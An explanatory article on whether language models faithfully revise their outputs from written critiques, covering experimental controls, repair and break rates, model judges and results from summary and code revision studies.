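# Whether language models can faithfully use written critiques to revise their outputs

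## What revising from a written critique involves

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to draft summaries, essays, code and answers to questions, and when a draft falls short, they often write back to say what is wrong with it. The model then generates a new draft with that comment included in its input. The new draft may address the criticism or only appear to, and it may spoil parts of the first draft that were fine.

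The first attempt is the *draft*. A *critique* is a written comment, by a person or a model, that says what is wrong with the draft or how to improve it. The *revision* is the new output, and the *reviser* is the model that writes it, which may differ from the model that wrote the draft. *Guided revision* uses a critique from outside the reviser. In *self-correction*, the model gets no critique, test result or answer key and has to find the faults itself.

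A critique gives more information than most other feedback. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on machine-written text, compares several feedback formats using a one-line summary of a passage about artificial intelligence. A relevance score of 0.7 shows that the summary is missing something, and the comment "Misses the ethical concerns" specifies what.

The mechanics of guided revision are simple. Software joins everything the reviser needs into one text. For summaries of posts on the forum site Reddit, the prompt in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) contains the post, the original summary, a judge's comment and a closing line, "Your revision:", after which the model starts writing. It writes the whole summary afresh. Nothing carries the good sentences over automatically, so a fact from the draft survives only if the model writes it again.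 (Models that change files through editing tools, as many do when they work on code, are a partial exception.)

### One summary, four revisions

Suppose someone posts on a forum about a flatmate who moved out a month before the lease ended and left £400 of rent unpaid. The poster still holds the flatmate's £500 deposit. The flatmate wants the deposit back now and offers to repay the rent in four monthly instalments. The poster asks what to do.

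A model summarises the post in three sentences, in the poster's voice: "My flatmate moved out a month early and owes £400 in rent. I still hold her £500 deposit, which she wants back. What should I do?" A reader comments: "The summary leaves out her offer to repay the rent in four monthly instalments." The comment correctly identifies one omission. Here are four revisions a model might write.

| What the reviser did | Revision |
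|---|---|
| Applied the critique and kept the rest | My flatmate moved out a month early and owes £400 in rent, which she offers to repay in four monthly instalments. I still hold her £500 deposit, which she wants back. What should I do? |
| Ignored the critique | My flatmate left a month before our lease ended and owes £400 in rent. I am still holding her £500 deposit, and she wants it back. What should I do? |
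| Applied the critique in part | My flatmate moved out a month early and owes £400 in rent, which she offers to repay. I still hold her £500 deposit, which she wants back. What should I do? |
| Fixed the omission but dropped a correct fact | My flatmate moved out a month early and owes £400 in rent. She offers to repay it in four monthly instalments. What should I do? |

The revision that ignores the critique is easy to mistake for a real attempt because the wording has changed in several places, so the amount of change is a poor guide to whether the reviser used the critique. The partial revision mentions an offer, which might satisfy a hurried reader, but it still leaves out the poster's difficulty, which is waiting four months for the money. The revision without the deposit would pass any check for the instalments alone. Its writer dropped the deposit to fit the instalments into three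 sentences, so a reader would not know that the poster already holds enough money to cover the debt.

Recent models make all of these mistakes. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label 842 revisions. Fewer than half addressed everything in the feedback, and some of these still failed because they broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met.

### Five abilities

To revise its output faithfully and reliably, a model has to understand the critique, find the fault, fix it, leave the rest unchanged, and reject the critique if it is wrong. A model can be good at some of these and bad at others.

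People write critiques in ordinary language and in a hurry, so a reviser first has to understand what a critique means. A critique that names the missing detail, such as "Her offer to repay the rent in four monthly instalments", needs little interpretation. "This misses what she's proposing" calls for the same change, but the reviser has to work out what the proposal is.

A wrong number is easy to locate because it appears at a specific place in the draft. When a fact is missing, the reviser has to compare the draft with the post and decide where the fact belongs. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, introduced omissions into good answers by deleting an essential detail and smoothing over the gap. In one of their examples, a database command that deletes inactive users loses its condition and now deletes every user, but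 the altered sentence still reads perfectly well.

A critique can help a model by identifying much of what needs fixing. In *REFINEBENCH*, a set of 1,000 hard problems for testing revision, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models left to self-correct struggle mostly with knowing what to fix, rather than with fixing it. But knowing where the problem is does not always make it easy to fix. Adding the instalments to a summary means copying a fact from the post. If a critique only identifies the third step of a calculation as wrong, the model has to redo the mathematics from there, and it may be no better at that step than it was the first time.

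Some researchers find it necessary to insist on preserving the rest, although it sounds like the least demanding of the five. *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses human critiques to improve the models that score other models' answers, includes an editing prompt that lets the reviser make only the changes explicitly ordered in the critique. The reviser may not make others, even to correct errors or improve the style. If the critique marks a fact as wrong, the reviser may replace only that fact.

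Such strictness makes the critique's effect easy to see, but many users would be glad to have a second mistake fixed along with the one they noticed. Preserving the rest of a draft also has to mean preserving only what is still true after the change. If a critique correctly points out that the unpaid rent was £600, and the draft says that the deposit covered the debt, changing only the number would leave a summary that contradicts itself.

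The last ability, declining a mistaken critique, can conflict with the others. Suppose the reader had commented that the deposit was £400, when the post says £500. A model that understood the comment, found the number and changed only that, as asked, would have made a correct summary false. To know when to decline, the model has to evaluate the critique. Here it can check the comment against the post, but with a hard question and no source to consult, it has to weigh its own reasoning against the commenter's. An experiment that uses only correct critiques can't show whether a model evaluates comments or simply follows them.

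### Training stages and model judges

How well a model revises from a critique depends partly on its training, which for current models happens in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. This produces a *base model*, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task. Because a base model simply continues text, it may be as likely to follow a draft and a critical comment with a second critical comment as with a revision.

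*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with the output the developers want. The model learns to imitate those outputs. When the inputs are instructions and the outputs are good responses, this is called *instruction tuning*. It makes the model far more likely to treat "add the instalments" as a request.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own outputs instead of imitating examples, a scoring process rewards the better ones, and training makes similar outputs more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two prominent kinds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and code, the reward depends on whether a program or answer key (a *verifier*)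 finds the output correct. The difference may matter when a critique is wrong, because the person who wrote it might well prefer a revision that follows it, while a verifier rewards only the right answer.

Developers train *reasoning models* to write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before giving a final answer. These steps take more computation. When revising, a model can use them to reread the critique and check the draft against the task, though it may not use them well.

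These labels overlap more than they seem to. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the published training recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with publicly available weights. The recipe starts with a small round of supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The model is then fine-tuned on its best outputs so far and goes through more reinforcement learning. When a reasoning model revises better than an instruction-tuned one, their training usually differs in several ways, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to any single stage.

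Researchers also need to grade thousands of revisions, and they often have a second model do it, a *model used as judge*. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a *rubric*, a list of criteria, for each problem and had it answer yes or no to every item. They found 90% agreement between its answers and those of human experts, compared with 81% to 85% for five other models.

A grade for overall quality can miss the change that a critique asked for. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise the damaged answers with and without a critique, then used a strong judge in two ways. When they told the judge what the planted fault was and asked whether a revision had repaired it, the judge agreed closely with human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81). They then took 205 cases in which the larger of their two revisers had repaired the fault only with the critique. When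 they showed the same judge both revisions without mentioning the fault and asked which was better, it chose the repaired one only 54.6% of the time. Checking directly for the requested change is more trustworthy, provided that someone also checks the rest of the text.

### Why faithful revision matters

People often ask language models for revisions. The usual source for this is WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Lee and colleagues report that about 10.24% of 159,134 WildChat queries, or some 16,000, asked for some form of revision, whether or not the user said what to change. This figure is an estimate because a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classified the queries. The analysis covered only English.

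Other counts differ widely. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also used WildChat and put 26.51% of user messages in a broader category, which covers any renewed attempt where the user clarifies the request or gives explicit or implicit feedback. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, recorded 1,058 recruited participants talking to 20 models, some of them much newer, and classed only 2.9% of user messages as re-attempts or revisions. They classed 57% as extending or building on the earlier task. Newer models may need less correcting, but the boundary between extending and correcting is also blurred. One participant found a travel checklist generic but asked for a structured breakdown without saying so, which some annotators might count as a critique and others might not.

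In programming the rate is much higher. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands in a software project. In the sessions with one agent, Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. These were open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical, and not every rejection tells the agent what to change. Even so, 10% seems about right for general chat when WildChat was collected, but too low for coding work now.

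Unfaithful revisions can also do harm beyond the conversation, because some methods train models on revisions. In an early study of summaries, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected human critiques and had a model write several revisions from each one. They used a model to choose the revision that best incorporated the critique, then fine-tuned a model to produce that revision directly from the original post, without the critique. If the chosen revision is the one that lost the deposit, the model is trained to leave deposits out, and nothing in the training example marks the loss as a mistake. Jin and colleagues at Meta train on revisions made from users' follow-up messages and discard any that a scoring model rates below the original answer. This removes some of the bad revisions, but one that fixes one thing and drops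 another can still score higher than the draft.

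## How to tell whether the critique caused the improvement

Suppose the revised summary of the flatmate's debt includes the four instalments the reader asked for. The critique seems to have worked, but the model might have added them anyway. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt can be better than the first by luck. The model also had the draft in view this time and could have noticed the omission without the critique. Even a bare request to revise suggests that something is wrong with the draft, because people rarely ask for a new version of something they like.

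Researchers can test whether a critique caused an improvement by comparing the revision with what the model would have written without the critique. They have several ways to estimate this baseline, and the same critique can look useful or useless depending on which one they choose.

### Choosing a comparison

The most direct control is to have the same model revise the same draft without a critique. If the model removes faults more often with the critique, and the two prompts are otherwise the same, the critique caused the difference.

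A closer comparison replaces the critique with a placebo that looks like feedback but carries no useful content. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) reports lie-detection experiments in which the reviser saw the words "No feedback." instead of GPT-4's critique. Accuracy still rose slightly above GPT-3's first answers, so trying again helped a little, but most of the gain disappeared. Critiques shuffled between examples also did significantly worse than the real ones. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) uses a more careful placebo for software tests, which keeps the real feedback's template and amount of history but randomly reassigns the test inputs and fault labels.

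*Resampling* removes the draft as well. The model gets only the original task and generates as many new answers as the revision method generates revisions. This is always possible after a wrong answer, so a critique that doesn't lead to better results than resampling may not be worth writing. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) made this comparison and found that repairing programs was not always better than sampling new ones on the same budget, especially when the budget was small. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), examines when self-correction produces better final answers than other approaches.

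*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Verma gave small code models up to eight retries on each of 378 Python tasks. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt. It eventually solved 68.8% when shown its failed program and the test results, a gain of 12.2 points that many papers would credit to the feedback. It also reached 68.8% when the test results were replaced with only a notice that the program was incorrect, and it reached 74.9% when it started afresh each time without seeing the failed program.

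Verma's explanation is that the old program hindered the model. When the models could see their failed program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. *Unleashing the True Potential of LLMs* (2025) reports similar evidence. When an answer was judged wrong, using that verdict only as a signal to generate again gave significantly more accurate answers than adding it to the prompt.

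Fresh attempts are not generally better than repair. In Verma's experiment, the methods were statistically tied at 7 billion parameters, which is still a small model. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) covers four larger or newer models. For the three stronger ones, repair with error messages matched or beat fresh attempts while using less text, but the fresh attempts also used a more random sampling setting, which could have affected the comparison. The content of the feedback matters too. In one set of tasks that required specialist knowledge, Yen and colleagues found that critiques written with the grading rubric in view led to repairs of 73.8% of failed requirements, compared with 36.5% for fresh attempts.

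Feedback can also beat a placebo without beating resampling, because helpful content doesn't guarantee that revising works better than starting afresh. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, took 290 cases in which a very small code model had failed in all eight of its earlier attempts. Showing the model its failed program along with facts from running it solved 26 of them, 15 more than a placebo that replaced the facts with generic bullet points of the same shape, so the content seems to have helped. Yet fresh attempts also solved 26. İşcan's interpretation is that the facts made up for the harm of showing the failed program, which on its own led to 18 fewer solutions than starting afresh. The result is fragile, since the advantage over the placebo changed direction in a small separate sample.

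Resampling also requires a way to recognise the right answer. A test suite makes this easy for code, but the reader of the flatmate summary would have to read eight new summaries when a single comment might have been enough.

It is hard to compare models as revisers when each revises its own draft, because the better writer starts with fewer mistakes to repair, and they are probably harder ones. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which two models re-solved 500 arithmetic problems after seeing each other's worked solutions. Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 initial mistakes, while Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81. Mistral's higher correction rate doesn't show that it is the better reviser, because the two models had different mistakes to correct and different solutions to learn from.

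Giving every reviser the same draft ensures that they all start with the same faults. This also helps when comparing critiques. In *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a translator model revises the same initial translation under every version of the feedback, so differences in the first draft can't make one version look better than another. Using a fixed draft makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a model may treat another model's draft differently from its own.

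### Counting repairs and losses

So far, a successful revision has meant one that corrects a wrong draft. But revision can also make a right draft wrong, and both changes affect final accuracy. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right. The *repair rate*, *r*, is the share of wrong drafts that become right. The *break rate*, *b*, is the share of right drafts that become wrong.

After one round, the right answers come from two places. A share *a* was right already, and a fraction 1 − *b* of those survive. A share 1 − *a* was wrong, and a fraction *r* of those get repaired. The new accuracy, *a*′, is therefore

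*a*′ = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*r* − *ab*, which is repairs minus losses. This is positive when (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ab*. As long as some drafts are wrong and some right ones break, dividing both sides by (1 − *a*)*b* gives the condition for a gain:

*r*/*b* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose a model gets 80% of its drafts right, then repairs 20% of the wrong ones and breaks 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 200 are wrong and 800 are right, so the model repairs 40 and breaks 40. Accuracy stays at 80% even though the model is four times as likely to repair a wrong draft as to break a right one. In the condition above, both sides equal 4.

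The same two rates would help a weaker model and hurt a stronger one. A model that starts with 600 right answers gains 80 and loses 30, ending with 650. One that starts with 900 gains 20 and loses 45, ending with 875. Revision raises accuracy only if the repair rate is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the loss rate, where *a* is the share of drafts that are right. Reitich points out that this threshold rises steeply, from 3 when 75% of drafts are right to 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a model that breaks more than one in 19 right answers loses accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. So a model that gains accuracy from revision on a hard benchmark may lose accuracy on an easy one.

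In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the condition in a form equivalent to *a* < *r*/(*r* + *b*). In the example, the right-hand side is 0.8. If the two rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards that value wherever it starts. A model that begins at 60% goes to 65%, then to 68.75%, and never passes 80%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same curve in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and found that it closely fitted five rounds of self-correction by several models. It is less clear whether the curve would fit revision from critiques, because each new critique may concern a different fault, and the faults left after several rounds may be harder to fix.

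A model's *r* and *b* are not fixed either. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and 28 of them stopped passing. When the prompt also contained material from a second model, 100 stopped passing.

### Studies that retry only wrong answers

Many experiments send back only the drafts that a verifier has rejected. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), the model gets feedback only if its answer is wrong. Yen and colleagues stop at the first success, and so does Verma. The model never revises a right answer in these designs, so *b* is zero even if the model would have made some right answers wrong. The formula becomes *a*′ = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*, and accuracy can't fall. Yang and colleagues show that over many rounds it climbs towards 100% as long as *r* stays above zero.

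Reitich illustrates the difference with results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 for GPT-4 on 200 school maths problems. When the model reviewed its answers unaided, the number right fell from 191 to 183. When it retried only the answers that an answer key marked wrong, the number rose from 191 to 195. The second result must come from 4 corrections and no new errors, because the model did not retry the 191 right answers. The first could come from anything between no corrections with 8 new errors and 9 corrections with 17 new errors, and only a record of each answer before and after the review could show which occurred.

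Testing revision only on failed drafts is reasonable if people will use the system that way, as they do when code has a good test suite. But it gives poor evidence of how a model handles comments on drafts that may already be right. In these experiments, any critique also signals that the draft is wrong, regardless of its content. Researchers can still detect some of the damage that revision does. If a draft fails one of ten requirements, they can record all ten and see whether the revision breaks any of the other nine.

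### Planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the no-critique control at scale and gave both revisers the same drafts. They started with 500 difficult prompts, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model, which they assumed to be right. Gemini 3 Flash then made four flawed versions of each answer, for 2,000 drafts in all. One version swapped a cause with its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one replaced a name or number with a plausible wrong one, and one reversed a piece of logic, such as a comparison in code. The model changed as little else as possible. Annotators checked 64 of the drafts and judged 92.2% of them to be clearly wrong.

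The same model wrote a short, casual comment on each draft, like one a hurried user might type, explaining how to fix the fault. Each reviser then revised the draft twice, once with the comment and once with only a general instruction to improve the answer. The larger reviser was Gemini 3 Flash again, and the smaller was Qwen3-8B. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked the repairs.

For the second half of the study, the researchers took 1,000 pieces of real feedback from public collections of conversations. They kept complaints that would apply to anyone with the same question and left out personal preferences, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan.

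| Drafts | Reviser | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback | Judge preferred the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Larger | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.8% |
| Real feedback | Larger | 89% | 70% | 34.0% |
| Real feedback | Smaller | 53% | 26% | 54.0% |

(The last column covers only cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the one without did not. The paper's tables give slightly different repair rates for the smaller reviser on planted errors, 80.8% and 49.2%.)

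The larger reviser fixed most of the planted faults without comments, and the comments added about nine points. Without this control, its 95.6% would look like near-perfect use of feedback. The smaller reviser gained around 35 points, or 32 by the paper's tables, because it found far fewer faults by itself. Some of each gain may have come from learning that the answer was wrong, since a comment with only that information helped a little.

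The planted faults are probably easier to find than a model's own, because a model inserted each one into an otherwise sound answer, whereas natural mistakes tend to be ones the model couldn't avoid. The lower unaided rates on real conversations are consistent with this. The experiment also measures how often revisions fix errors but barely measures how often they make an answer worse, because every draft in the planted set was meant to be wrong and every comment came from the model that had planted the fault. The judge had instructions to look for new errors in the revisions, but the human annotators reported that they couldn't guarantee there were none.

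The figures for real feedback need more caution. The kappa of 0.81 between people and the judge applies only to planted errors. On a sample of 63 real cases it was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Many real complaints include no correction, so the judge had no reliable standard to apply, and the researchers call the measure an approximation. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the labels are the same, so the judge may be better than 0.24 suggests. But if the judge tended to favour revisions that visibly responded to the complaint, it would exaggerate the benefit of feedback. The gains of 19 and 27 points are plausible given the cleaner result on planted errors, but their size is quite uncertain.

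### When the judge misses the repair

Many studies only have a model judge pick the better of two answers. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this for all of the larger reviser's planted-error cases, the judge preferred the revision written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one written with it in 27.2%. The rest were ties. By this measure alone, the feedback made the answers slightly worse.

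That isn't necessarily an error, because the reviser usually fixed the fault with or without feedback, and the version without feedback may have been better in other respects. It is harder to excuse the judge's choices in the 205 cases where the reviser fixed the fault only with feedback, since it chose the version that still contained the fault 39.0% of the time. On real feedback, it chose the apparently uncorrected version of the larger reviser's answer 62.8% of the time, though with a kappa of 0.24, some of those versions may have been fine.

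The judge could detect a fault when it was the only difference between two answers, picking the original over its damaged copy at least 96.6% of the time. But two revisions of the same draft differ in many other ways, and the ones written without feedback contained more changes of style. The researchers think the judge favored the polished style and overlooked the fault.

They also found that models are worse at judging repairs they could not have made themselves. Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller reviser's work. It picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same fault alone, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. This complicates research on critiques, because a critique is most valuable when the model would otherwise fail, and those are the cases where a judge of similar ability is least reliable.

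An extra round of revision didn't solve the problem. The researchers took the larger reviser's failed attempts and revised each one again, once with feedback and once without. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback fixed the fault, the judge preferred that version 34.2% of the time.

Studies that rely on a judge's overall preference may therefore underrate critiques, particularly when the reviser is strong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use this to explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that a scoring model preferred answers regenerated from scratch to answers that used the user's feedback. The explanation is reasonable, but some of the feedback in that study may also have been unhelpful. Even a judge told what to look for needs checking against human labels on each kind of data, given the drop in kappa from 0.81 to 0.24.

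Random grading errors can distort repair and break rates even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose a reviser only rewords its drafts, without changing whether any answer is correct. If 80% of the answers are right and the judge misgrades 5% at random, with independent errors before and after revision, some answers will seem to have been repaired or broken. The measured repair rate would be about 21% and the measured break rate about 6%, close to the rates in the worked example, even though the true rates are zero. A researcher can estimate this noise by having the judge grade reworded answers whose correctness hasn't changed.

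## Human critiques of summaries

In an early test of whether models can use human critiques, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) had an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters summarise Reddit posts. They used the largest model because smaller ones almost always failed a simpler test, removing specified words from a sentence.

A data-labelling company supplied 31 experienced annotators. For each summary, an annotator wrote a short, free-form critique of its most important shortcoming, as well as an ideal summary of the post. Of the critiques in the training set, 77% concerned missing information, 16% accuracy, and most of the rest coherence. The model wrote five revisions from each critique and picked the one that seemed to follow it best.

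Human evaluators checked whether each new summary addressed the main point of the critique, using a separate set of 500 posts. They also ranked the summaries by quality. The win rate below is how often a summary ranked above the draft, with ties counting as half, so 50% means no improvement.

| How the summary was written | Fixed the main point | Win rate over the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Revised with the critique, model's pick of five | 57.4% | 69.1% |
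| Revised with the critique, random pick of five | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| Revised with no critique | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| Written from scratch by a person | 74.0% | 83.2% |

The random pick is the fairest comparison with the revision made without a critique, because the model didn't select either one. Seeing the critique raised the share of summaries that fixed the main point by about 19 percentage points. But the model still missed that point half the time, even though the critique stated it and the average draft was only about 29 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The experiment's length limit may explain some of these misses. Generation stopped at 48 tokens, and the researchers deleted any unfinished last sentence, so a revision that added the missing fact at the end could lose it.

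The win rate was 63.9% with the critique and 59.4% without it, so about two thirds of the gain over 50% came from simply asking for a better summary. One likely reason is that the drafts had room for more detail, since the annotators' ideal summaries averaged 41 tokens. A model that adds detail will sometimes add what the critic wanted, even without seeing the critique.

The same annotator wrote both the critique and the ideal summary, so the 74.0% for human summaries doesn't quite show how a person would do without seeing the critique. Evaluators judged that about a quarter of these summaries didn't address the shortcoming, even though the writers already had it in mind. Either the writers had no room for a fix or the evaluators disagreed with them about what counted as one. In both cases, a perfect reviser might also have scored well below 100%.

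Annotators also took almost as long to write a critique (183 seconds on average) as to write an ideal summary (196 seconds), so someone who wants one good summary of a text this short might as well write it.

### Choosing among several revisions

Some of the five revisions from a critique may fix a fault that the others miss. To choose among them, Scheurer and colleagues asked the model, in five different wordings, whether each revision improved on the draft in light of the critique. They kept the revision with the highest average probability of "Yes". This raised the share of revisions that fixed the main point from 49.6% to 57.4%.

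A perfect selector could have done much better. If each revision had an independent 49.6% chance of fixing the main point, at least one of the five would fix it in about 97% of cases (1 − (1 − 0.496)⁵). The true ceiling is lower because some critiques are consistently hard for the model, but it is unlikely to be as low as 57%. The five revisions probably often included a good one that the model did not select.

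A separate test on 200 posts also suggests that the selector was weak. Human evaluators preferred its choice to a random one 56.0% of the time, and one of the five wordings did no better than chance. When the longest revision was chosen instead, evaluators preferred it 65.0% of the time. Choosing by length works here because most of the critiques complained of missing information, and it would presumably do badly with a critic who found the summary too long. The researchers preferred to ask the model because that method doesn't depend on what the critiques are about.

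They had used a different method in an earlier, smaller study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022). They wrote critiques of 100 summaries themselves and had the model generate 20 revisions of each. Software converted each critique and revision into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selected the revision whose embedding was closest to the critique's. The selected revisions incorporated at least one point from the critique 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions generated without the critique.

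This works if the critique describes the text that the critic wants. For example, the critique "Her offer to repay the rent in four monthly instalments" resembles a summary that mentions the instalments. But when the researchers tried the method on the 2023 critiques, its choices beat random ones 48.3% of the time, no better than chance. They believe this is because many annotators wrote these critiques in many different ways, whereas the writers of the 2022 critiques were told to say how to improve the summary.

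This explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it. The critique "This misses what she's proposing" has little in common with a list of instalments. A critique of accuracy might even favour the wrong revision, since "The deposit wasn't £400" is probably closer in meaning to a summary that repeats the £400 than to one that gives the correct £500.

The results of the two experiments also differ on how much a model can improve a summary without a critique. The win rate without one was 50.3% in 2022, which is no improvement, and 59.4% in 2023. The 2023 figure deserves more weight because the 2022 experiment had only 100 summaries, which the researchers graded themselves.

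Selection can also happen before the model revises, by choosing among critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a passage, to critique such summaries and to revise them. All the training revisions responded to human critiques, but in the test each model revised its own summaries using its own critiques.

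One of their examples shows a faithful revision. The task is to summarise the setting of a story about a king who turns out to be a character in the game Minecraft. The draft describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The revision adds "in the video game Minecraft" and changes almost nothing else.

Overall, the larger models' revisions beat their drafts, while the smallest models gained little or nothing. Revising with a critique seemed to beat revising without one only if the model first wrote several critiques and kept the one it rated most helpful. Even then, the advantage could disappear when the other methods used a similar amount of computation. Picking the best of eight fresh summaries did about as well, and picking the best of eight revisions written without a critique may have done better. The results were noisy, but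 like the resampling experiments on code, they suggest that some of the apparent benefit of critiques comes from having more attempts to choose from.

Saunders and colleagues also measured how much human critics miss. They asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, then had others critique them. The critics found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time when shown a model's critiques. So a reviser that follows a human critique perfectly will still leave many flaws in place, at least when someone has hidden them well.

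### Critiques that specify the edit

Most of Scheurer and colleagues' critiques asked for something to be added. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) studies the reverse problem, summaries that include claims the source doesn't support. Annotators checked 2,561 machine-written summaries from a standard collection and found factual errors in 71.1% of them. For each faulty summary, the annotator explained the error, wrote an instruction for fixing it from a template such as "remove" or "replace", and then edited the summary as little as possible. One summary named the series *Planet Earth II*, which doesn't appear in the article, and the instruction was to remove the name.

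The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 700 of these examples to reproduce the annotator's edit. They also tried GPT-3.5 without extra training. The table gives two automatic scores, one for word overlap with the annotator's edit (out of 100) and one for consistency with the article (out of 1). The fine-tuned model in the table is the largest, with about 11 billion parameters.

| Summary | Overlap with the human edit | Factual consistency |
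|---|---|---|
| Draft | 76.0 | 0.704 |
| Fine-tuned model, no instruction | 77.0 | 0.835 |
| Fine-tuned model, with instruction | 88.7 | 0.904 |
| GPT-3.5, no instruction | 36.8 | 0.892 |
| GPT-3.5, with instruction | 72.2 | 0.910 |
| Human edit | 100 | 0.905 |

The fine-tuned model made about two thirds of its gain in consistency without an instruction, much like the gain in quality in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment. However, this model had an advantage because every draft in its training data contained an error, so it had learned to expect one. Without the instruction, the overlap between its revisions and the human edits barely rose, which suggests that it was often making a different change from the one the annotator wanted.

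The model did what the annotator wanted far more reliably when it had the instruction. In a check of 100 revisions, human evaluators judged that 97% were more consistent with the article than the draft was, and that 91% followed the instruction. This is much better than GPT-3's 49.6% on the Reddit posts, but the task was easier. The model was trained specifically for it, the templates left little to interpret, and deleting a false detail is simpler than working out where to add a missing one.

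GPT-3.5 removed errors at least as well but changed much more of the text. Even with the instruction, its revisions overlapped less with the human edit than the unedited draft did. Liu and colleagues conclude that it lacked control over what it changed. That seems right for the revisions made without an instruction, which must have been close to complete rewrites. The score of 72.2 with the instruction is harder to interpret, because different annotators' edits of the same summary overlapped by only about 72. By this measure, GPT-3.5 came about as close to the annotator's edit as another person would, although that person would not have seen the instruction.

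### How the figures have moved since

All of these results are dated, and current models are far more capable. It is hard to say exactly how the figures have changed, because newer work on revising summaries often replaces the human critic with a model. For example, in *LLM-ReSum* (2026), a model scores a summary for clarity, accuracy and coverage, explains each score in a sentence or two, and then revises the summary to fix every problem it flagged.

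The closest recent equivalent to the 2023 experiment is Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test on real user feedback, which covers general chat. The table compares its fix rates with the earlier ones. The last column is the increase in fix rate from the critique, as a share of the faults the model didn't fix without it. For GPT-3 this is (49.6 − 30.8) / (100 − 30.8), or 27%.

| Study and reviser | Fixed with critique | Fixed without | Share of the remaining faults fixed |
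|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-3 (2023) | 49.6% | 30.8% | 27% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Qwen3-8B (2026) | 53% | 26% | 36% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash (2026) | 89% | 70% | 63% |

The critique added 19 points for both GPT-3 and Gemini 3 Flash, but Gemini left far fewer faults for the critique to help with, and it fixed most of those once it had the critique. Qwen, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly better with critiques than a model about 20 times its size had done three years earlier. These comparisons are rough, since the tasks differ and the model that judged the 2026 revisions agreed poorly with people on real feedback. Still, the improvement from 27% to 63% is large enough that some of it is probably real.

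Models still struggle to revise their outputs on harder tasks. Yen and colleagues describe a model that answered an off-topic question about earning money from art. After feedback that it should have declined, the model answered again and changed only which side job it recommended. Long research reports are also harder to revise than short summaries, and *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) describes the agents that write these reports as unreliable at revising them.

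Newer studies also examine how revision affects qualities that the critique doesn't mention. *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) revised summaries with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. Feedback from another model listed unsupported sentences, missing key facts and unnecessary sentences. The drafts scored 78.0 out of 100 for faithfulness to the source, 46.4 for completeness and 76.4 for conciseness.

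Feedback only about missing facts raised completeness to 62.0 and improved the other two scores as well. Feedback only about unnecessary sentences raised conciseness to 86.3, but completeness fell to 44.2 and faithfulness to 76.7. A model told to cut will sometimes cut something important. The 2023 experiment couldn't have detected this, because it recorded only whether the revision fixed the main point and how good it was overall.

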